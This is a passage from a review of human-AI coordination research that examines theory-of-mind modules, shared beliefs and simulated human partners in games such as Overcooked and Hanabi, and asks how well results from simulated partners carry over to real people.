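Two other experiments looked for an improvement in both teamwork and people's opinion of it. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), people played a game in which they made burgers in a shared kitchen with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. The agent had an optional "theory of mind" module that read the game history at regular intervals and wrote a short note on the person's habits and how the agent should adapt. The module was told to note, for example, whether the person preferred to prepare ingredients or serve meals, so the note was mostly a first-order model.

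Before the experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the agent with a fixed, rule-based partner. It averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. They call this improvement significant, but each version played only ten games and the scores varied widely. The p-value calculated from the published standard deviations is about 0.12.

They then recruited 80 people and kept the data from 68. Everyone played three games with each version of the agent, and the ability to send messages varied between groups. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

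| Who could send messages | People | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| The agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| The person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |

None of the score differences between the two versions was significant. Averaged over all 68 people, the module lowered the score by about 0.2 points, whereas it had added 20.5 points with the rule-based partner. Participants agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it had the module (p < 0.001), but the effect was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. They judged this mainly by whether the agent's actions complemented their own. Most of those who could send messages rarely did, and said that writing to the agent interfered with the cooking.

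Taking each person's best score from three games reduces the effect of early mistakes, but early mistakes are what an agent should help a new partner avoid. If the module helped only in the first game and people later did equally well without it, their best scores would not show the benefit. Average scores in the first game would be a better test of ad hoc teamwork.

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tried showing people what the agent believed about them. In their version of the tool-fetching task, the fetcher infers the person's workstation from their movements. Whenever the person moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. It commits to a station once its probability passes 0.95. With two equally likely stations, one step away from the first is enough, since it raises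 the second's probability from 0.5 to 0.952.

The analysis included 279 of the 313 people recruited. One group saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could see this by pressing a button, and a third could not see it. The information gave people a chance to notice a misunderstanding and move more clearly. It made no significant difference to the number of steps (p = 0.965), the time taken (p = 0.928), satisfaction (p = 0.11) or mental workload (p = 0.235).

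The paper's title nevertheless claims that sharing beliefs "boosts collaboration perception". This claim rests on participants' written answers. Among those without the information, 36 per cent expressed confusion about the fetcher, while 49 per cent of those who always saw it described deliberately trying to influence the fetcher. ChatGPT identified these themes and one of the researchers checked them. The answers suggest that the two groups thought about the fetcher differently, but the satisfaction scale measures more directly how people felt about the collaboration, and it did not detect a benefit.

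The information may have come too late to be useful. The fetcher's beliefs followed directly from the person's own moves, and a person who had already taken an ambiguous step could not take it back. Correcting a person's picture of the agent can improve the result only if the person still has a better action available and would not have chosen it anyway. In the card task, people still had a better action available at nearly every turn, which may be why the correction changed their choices.

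### When the agent can stop modelling

Partners who stay together may need less of this effort over time. People who share a country's traffic rules, for example, rarely have to think about what other drivers believe. In *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2024) simulated how two artificial agents could reach a similar state. They define common ground as information that both partners have and know they both have.

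The agents played a cooperative card game with 98 numbered cards. Players take turns placing cards on four piles, two of which count up and two down, and try to play as many as possible without revealing their hands. A player who places a card too eagerly can make a partner's card unplayable. Each agent watched how readily its partner played cards and adjusted its own eagerness to fit. Once its partner's behaviour had stopped changing and its own adjustments had stopped improving the score, the agent assumed that they had common ground and stopped updating its model.

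The pairs scored 87 to 90, significantly better than agents that played selfishly, and their scores remained stable after both agents had stopped modelling each other. However, once they have stopped, the agents will not discover a better joint strategy if one exists.

The shortcut can also fail, because each agent decides alone whether common ground exists and, like the generals on their hilltops, can't be sure what the other has concluded. If one stops adapting while the other continues, their strategies diverge and the pair slowly returns to selfish play. If both are wrong about having common ground, this happens quickly. The agents can recover by starting to model each other again, so an agent using the shortcut needs to keep watching the score.

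No people took part, and the agents had far more practice than a new human partner would allow. They played 100 rounds of 50 games, and one of the quantities they adjusted depended on the average score over ten rounds, or 500 games. A person who has just met an agent may develop a routine much sooner by using conventions learned elsewhere, but the agent would have to know those conventions too.

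## How simulated partners are built and how well they stand in for people

Researchers can safely replay recorded choices only when the partner cannot react to the agent. For longer tasks, they need a program that stands in for the person and responds to each of the agent's moves. Such a program takes few resources to run, but its results are useful only to the extent that it behaves like a person.

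Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for this work in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a research version of the video game Overcooked and trained an imitation model on recordings of people playing it. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the imitation model they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. A test with real people showed that the simulation had correctly predicted which kind of agent would do better but had overstated the difference.

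### Hand-written rules

The simplest simulated partner follows rules that a designer wrote for each situation. For example, some *JaxAHT* teammates collect food in a fixed order. This kind of partner leaves out any behaviour the designer did not think of. It usually does not learn or adjust to the agent, and its versions differ only in the settings the designer chose.

Rule-based partners are useful for finding faults in an agent because the researcher always knows why the partner acted as it did, but they are a poor guide to how well the agent will do with people. In the burger-making experiment with GPT-4o mini, a module that took notes on the partner raised the average score with a rule-based partner but not with people, possibly because a rule-based partner has stable habits for the notes to describe, while people change their behaviour to suit the agent.

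Researchers can check a simulated partner's rules against recorded human moves. The common rule that people always take the shortest route fit the data poorly in the tool-fetching task, where participants often took extra steps.

### Imitation models

An imitation model learns from recorded human play instead of a designer's guesses. For each recorded position, it assigns a probability to every possible move. The training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the move the person made. The model therefore learns people's habits and common mistakes as well as their good play. It learns much less about positions that people rarely reached. One odd move can lead to such a position, where further odd moves become more likely.

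The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* shows how serious this can be. It uses Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints about what to play. A team can score up to 25 points, but its score drops to zero if it makes three mistakes. The researchers trained imitation models on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from one website. They then refined the models by self-play, minimizing

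(1 − λ) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ × D(imitation model ‖ refined model).

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets how closely the refined model must stay to the original. The table shows averages or ranges for the two models of each kind. The scores come from games in which each model played with copies of itself.

| | Imitation only | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, two players | 19.3 | 22.8 |
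| Games scoring zero, two players | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| Human moves predicted, two players | 66–71% | 63% |
| Average score, three players | 6.2 | 21.0 |
| Games scoring zero, three players | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Human moves predicted, three players | 51% | 43–44% |

In the human games the researchers published, the average scores were 23.4 with two players and 23.3 with three. Refinement brought the models' scores much closer to these averages but made the models worse at predicting individual moves. Rare blunders hardly affect the share of moves a model predicts correctly, but they can reduce a game's score to zero.

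To check the refined models further, the researchers paired them with the original imitation models and compared their overall habits with people's. The pairs usually coordinated well, although some games failed completely. When a hint was available in two-player games, people gave one on 47 per cent of turns, and the two refined models did so on 45 and 48 per cent. These similar averages are reassuring, but a model could give the right number of hints at the wrong times. The researchers left the most direct check, having people play with the models, to future work.

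Everyone in the recordings played by the same set of conventions, so the models represent people who know those conventions. An agent that does well with these models has shown that it can fit into an established community of players, but it may still do badly with someone who doesn't know the conventions. The models respond to what has happened in the current game, but do not learn from one game to the next as a person would. Training one model on thousands of players also blends their styles.

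Simulated partners for Overcooked often rely on far less data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used the recordings that Carroll and colleagues had released. They followed good practice by training the imitation models for their tests on games kept out of all other training, but this left only three to five recorded games for each kitchen. So few games cannot represent much of the variety among people, however well the model copies the players.

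### Populations of trained partners

Researchers can also do without human data by training many programs to do the task and using them as partners. The inputs are the task, its rewards and some method of making the programs behave differently. There are several such methods:

- **Skill levels:** Zhang, Liang and colleagues saved copies of each program from early, middle and late in its training.
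- **Unusual actions:** Maximum entropy population training (MEP), an older method that several studies use for comparison, gives programs a bonus for varied behaviour across the population.
- **Hidden preferences:** Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, gave each partner its own rewards for particular events. One partner lost points for standing still, another gained points for it, and a third lost points for picking up dishes.
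- **Blocked positions:** Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalized partners for coming close to a chosen situation, so that they had to find another way to cook.
- **Generated partners:** Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, recorded games between 24 trained programs, then trained a generator on them that could produce new styles of play.

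Kang and colleagues' penalty shows how such a method works. If the normal reward is R and the blocked situations are b₁, b₂ and so on, the partner receives

R − α × [1/(distance to b₁ + ε) + 1/(distance to b₂ + ε) + …].

The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. A partner that must avoid one side of the kitchen may learn to carry onions round the other. The agent then trains with partners that take different routes, without being told what each is avoiding.

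A half-trained program may act clumsily, but not because it misunderstood the instructions or struggled with the keyboard, as a new player might. People also keep learning as they play, whereas the programs usually stop learning before the test begins.

Researchers often check how much the programs differ from one another, but this does not establish how well they represent people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured variety in four populations by comparing the probabilities that programs gave to possible moves, with zero meaning that all programs behaved identically. Their own population scored 0.299 on average, and the other three scored 0.309, 0.336 and 0.429. Their agent learned from the least varied population but later did best with people. It had also trained in many different kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next, so the population was not the only cause. Still,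 the result is a reason not to use variety among programs as a measure of realism.

Wang and colleagues found that their training partners differed more from the test partners (0.331) than a program choosing moves at random did (0.298). The agent therefore could not succeed in the test just by memorizing its training partners, but this does not show that either group behaved like people.

### Language models given a personality

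A language model can play the partner without any recordings of the game. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a manual for Overcooked and a description of a personality. The manual covered the controls and the points for each task, from 3 for putting an onion in a pot to 20 for serving a finished soup. At every step, the model had to reply with a single move.

The simulated partners had three personalities. The agreeable partner gave way and helped with work that others had started. The extraverted partner took the lead and committed quickly. The neurotic partner hesitated and avoided handing over items unless its partner's intention was clear. A researcher can create another style by rewriting a paragraph, which is much easier than recruiting people who play that way.

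The simulated partner's behaviour comes from the model's general training and the designer's description of a personality type. The description stays the same throughout the game, so any learning or change of style must come from how the model reacts to events. Real people vary within each type. A cautious person may become bold after two successful handovers, or may be cautious only because the controls are unfamiliar.

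Sheng and Paleja based their approach on earlier evidence that personality prompts change how language models make decisions. That evidence supports using the prompts to create variety, their stated purpose, but it does not show that a model told to be agreeable moves like an agreeable person in a kitchen. Participants in their later experiment filled in a personality questionnaire so that future work could compare prompted models with people.

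In the experiment with people, the game advanced only after every player had chosen a move, and players could not talk. These rules stopped the agent from gaining an advantage through speed, but they also made the human game more like the simulated one. The results could carry over less well to a kitchen where people must act quickly and can talk.

### Whether the results carried over to people

These five 2026 kitchen studies each tested the same agents with simulated partners and with people. The table shows which agent had the highest average score in each test. The row for Sheng and Paleja covers their two-player Pipeline kitchen, where ingredients must pass through a long chain of steps.

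| Study | People | Agents tested with people | Best with simulated partners | Best with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liang and colleagues | 73 | 6 | New agent | New agent |
| Yang and colleagues | 66 | 3 | New agent | New agent |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 7 | New agent | New agent |
| Sheng and Paleja | 10 | 3 | New agent | New agent |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | 4 | Older agent | New agent |

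Results with simulated partners and with people agree most closely in the study by Kang and colleagues, whose agent came first in all five kitchens with both imitation models and people. Each of the 40 participants played 35 one-minute games. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between programs, which Kang and colleagues attribute to differences in participants' experience with Overcooked. In the study by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, each person played once with each agent in one of two kitchens, and the new agent did significantly better than the other five in both kitchens.

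Yang and colleagues used a kitchen game in which each player could see only the area around them. In the most open kitchen, their agent averaged 249.0 points with simulated partners, compared with 165.5 and 163.3 for the two other agents that they also tested with people. Their agent also scored highest with people, who most often ranked it first.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in every study the agent that did best with people was the one the researchers had just developed, and a new agent that lost would have made a less attractive paper. Sheng and Paleja also tested only their three strongest agents with people. A simulation may often identify a clear winner but rank the other agents in the wrong order.

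In the study by Wang and colleagues, each of the 36 participants played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents. The new agent read the record of recent games with its partner and adjusted its play. A second agent had trained with hidden-preference partners and a third with an MEP population. The fourth copied the moves of programs that had learned to play well with particular partners.

| Agent | Average score with simulated partners | Average score with people | Change |
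|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-preference agent | 41.1 | 40.5 | −0.6 |
| MEP agent | 40.3 | 53.0 | +12.7 |
| New agent | 38.3 | 63.5 | +25.2 |
| Copying agent | 26.2 | 51.0 | +24.8 |

The top three scores with simulated partners were too close to rank reliably. The hidden-preference agent had a larger lead over the copying agent, at 14.9 points, but with people it scored 10.5 points lower than the copying agent. The margins of error on the two agents' scores with people are about 5 and 4 points, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

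Changing the simulated partners could also change how the agents rank. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with two other sets of partners and concluded that relative performance was stable. The copying agent came last every time, but the hidden-preference agent came first with one of the new sets and third with the other, where the new agent came first.

Sheng and Paleja give figures that show what can happen to the size of a gain. Their agent's lead over the MEP agent in the two-player Pipeline kitchen was:

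| Partners | Lead over the MEP agent |
|---|---|
| Trained programs | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 106.8% |
| 10 people | 15.9% |

The lead measured with the trained programs was almost the same as with people, while the lead measured with the language model was more than six times as large. The close match may be partly luck, because with ten people and a p-value of 0.039, the true lead with people could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about twice the measured one.

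The kitchen in which the agent helped also differed between simulated and human teams. In Sheng and Paleja's second test, each team had two people and one agent. In simulations of the three-player Pipeline kitchen, the agent's lead was 17.1 per cent with trained programs as partners and 75.8 per cent with GPT-5-mini. The ten human teams showed no significant lead in that kitchen, but they showed one of about 10 per cent in a different kitchen, where players had to rely on each other for supplies. Ten teams are too few to rule out a real benefit in the Pipeline kitchen, but a designer could not have relied on either simulation to predict where the benefit would appear.

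Many recent results include no comparison with people. The Hanabi challenge ranks agents only by their scores with its refined imitation models. Yang and colleagues also tested their agent in Overcooked and a mining game, and Wang and colleagues tested theirs in a football game with three attackers, in each case with only programs as partners. The 2026 experiments on matching a partner's reasoning depth and on nested training also used only programs. The results may hold with people, but these experiments provide no evidence that they do.

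### Testing an agent on its own assumptions

An agent that trains with a particular partner model learns whatever earns points with that model, including ways to exploit its peculiarities. Testing the agent with the same model measures how well the training went, but it can't show whether the model resembles people, because the model's mistakes affect both the training and the test. In Yu and colleagues' matching game, each simulated partner did best with the agent that had trained for it.

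The problem is harder to spot when the training and test partners are different programs with a common origin. In the two-player Hanabi challenge, the test partners had learned from the full collection of games. An agent trained with an imitation model based on only the 1,858 published games scored 19.4 with them. An agent trained with an imitation model based on the full collection scored 22.6, almost as high as the test partners scored with each other (22.8).

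The extra 3.2 points may come from a better understanding of people, since more games show more accurately how people play. They may also come from habits that the two kinds of model share and people lack. Only games with people can separate these explanations. An agent trained without any human games scored 21.0, which cannot come from learning from the same recordings.

The researchers keep the test partners on their own server, require entrants to register, and limit each entrant to 1,000 games with them. This makes it difficult to tune an agent to those particular partners, but it cannot correct inaccuracies in how the partners represent people.

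The way Wang and colleagues built their test partners may also have affected their results. They gave these partners hidden preferences, and the hidden-preference agent's training partners were made the same way. That agent came first with the simulated partners and last with people, which would be expected if it had learned to suit this kind of program. But the new agent had also learned from games with hidden-preference partners, and it did best with people, so the shared method can be only part of the explanation.

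Choosing an agent's settings by its test scores creates a milder form of the problem. Kang and colleagues used the agent's scores with program partners to choose the penalty's strength and the number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen. Their experiment with people was an independent check on the result.

### Why a ranking or an effect size may not carry over

Suppose agent A does better than agent B with a stand-in. Each agent's score will probably change when a person replaces the stand-in. By simple arithmetic,

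A's lead with people = A's lead with the stand-in + (change in A's score − change in B's score).

Suppose AI agent A scores higher than agent B with human partners. If replacing the people with a simulated partner changes both scores by the same amount, A's lead stays the same, so the simulated partner can be much worse than people at the task and still give the right comparison. If the changes differ, the size of the lead will be wrong, and if B gains on A by at least A's original lead, A will no longer be ahead.

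In Wang and colleagues' scores, one agent kept its lead when people replaced simulated partners, and another lost it. The new agent led the copying agent by 12.1 points with simulated partners and 12.5 with people, because both agents' scores rose by about 25 points. The hidden-preference agent led the copying agent by 14.9 points with simulated partners but trailed it by 10.5 with people, because its own score fell by 0.6 while the copying agent's rose by 24.8.

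A simulation cannot show how much each agent's score changes when people replace the simulated partners, because calculating that change requires the agent's score with people. Previous experiments may suggest how large the change usually is, but a new kind of agent may affect people in a new way. This matters especially for an agent with a second-order model, because it is designed to change how its partner behaves, and a simulated partner may not react as a person would.

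The changes can be large even when a stand-in is highly accurate on individual moves. A two-player Hanabi game lasts about 65 moves, so a stand-in makes about 33 of them. If each has a 1 per cent chance of differing from what the person would have done, at least one will differ in 1 − 0.99³³, or 28 per cent, of games. With a 5 per cent chance, this rises to 82 per cent. Some of these differences will be harmless, but others will change the rest of the game.

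An agent can also predict people well but work poorly with them. Of the two-player agents that the Hanabi challenge scored on both, the imitation model trained on the published games predicted human moves best but scored lowest with the test partners, at 2.1 out of 25. The agent trained without human games predicted moves less well but scored highest.

### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism can work. Yang and colleagues studied an agent that estimates where its partner is when it cannot see them and what the partner is likely to do next. To test whether the estimates helped, they blocked them from reaching the part of the agent that chooses its moves and left everything else unchanged. The agent then scored lower, and the drop was largest with the partners that spent the most time out of sight.

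Both versions of the agent faced the same partners, so the estimates must have caused the difference. Such a clean comparison would be hard to make with people, who learn from the first version before meeting the second. But it supports this conclusion only for partners that move like the simulated ones.

Varying the task or the partners can show which assumptions the benefit depends on. Yang and colleagues' agent scored 63 per cent more than the next-best agent in a ring-shaped kitchen, but only 6 per cent more in a kitchen divided into two narrow workspaces. They suggest the ring helped because the partner had few possible routes, so its position was easier to guess. The agent may therefore be less useful with a person who often stops, turns back or wanders.

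Simulations can also create situations that researchers would struggle to arrange with people. Wang and colleagues let their agent get used to one partner, then replaced it with one that had a different preference. The agent needed between one and six games to do as well as it would have done without the switch. This was an abrupt change between two consistent styles, and a person who changes gradually, or in response to the agent, might be harder to follow.

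The agent's average score also depended on how many previous games it could see, rising from 33.9 with one to 41.1 with five, then falling to 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues think that older games had become misleading. If so, the best number of games depends on how quickly a partner changes, which researchers would have to measure with people.

How much a failure in simulation tells us about an agent depends on the simulated partner. If an agent fails with a partner that behaves exactly as the agent assumes, either the idea or its implementation is faulty, and the agent is not ready to work with people. When the partner is an arbitrary stand-in for a person, the fault may lie in the stand-in. For example, Wang and colleagues' copying agent did poorly with simulated partners but scored almost twice as much with people.

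### From recorded games to a live trial

Researchers should first test a simulated partner on human data they did not use to build it. They should hold out all the games of some people, not a random selection of moves, which would put each person's habits in both the training and the test data and make the model seem better at predicting new people than it is.

The held-out games can test more than single moves. Scores and the number of serious mistakes should vary as much among the stand-ins as among people. A stand-in should also respond to changes in its partner's behaviour the way people do. Checking this requires recordings that include partners who act somewhat like the new agent.

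A simulated partner used to test a second-order model has to form realistic beliefs as well as act realistically. It may predict people's actions well but their beliefs badly, because people who expect different things of the agent can make the same move. To check its beliefs, researchers can pause a game, ask people what they think the agent will do next, and compare their answers with what the simulated partner expects.

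Next, researchers should pair the agent with simulated partners designed to break its assumptions, such as one that ignores the agent, one that reads too much into its movements, one that changes its goal halfway, and one that starts as a beginner and improves. As in Yu and colleagues' matching game, the scores show what share of partners must behave as the agent assumes for it to outperform a simpler agent on average. Researchers can then measure that share in people. If small errors in the partner model remove the benefit, they should improve the agent before recruiting anyone.

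The last step is a live trial with new people. Before it starts, the researchers should write down the simulation's predicted ranking of the agents and the size of the predicted lead, so that the trial tests the simulation as well as the agent. The trial should include a competent agent with a first-order model and at least one agent that did badly in simulation, because testing only the winners cannot reveal a mistake like the one with the copying agent. For ad hoc teamwork, the first game with each agent matters most, and each person can play it only once, so the order in which people meet the agents should vary.

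The trial also has to be large enough. If each person plays with two agents, the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent level is roughly

7.8 × (s/d)²,

where d is the difference in average scores and s is the standard deviation of individual people's differences. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes a little over 30 people, and a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 200. With ten people, as in each of Sheng and Paleja's comparisons with a single human partner, only a difference of about one standard deviation is likely to show up.

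If the prediction fails, researchers can use records of the trial to help identify which assumption about people was wrong. They can then correct the simulated partner, but they will need to test it against a new group of people, because a model fitted to the first group's games would be expected to match those games.
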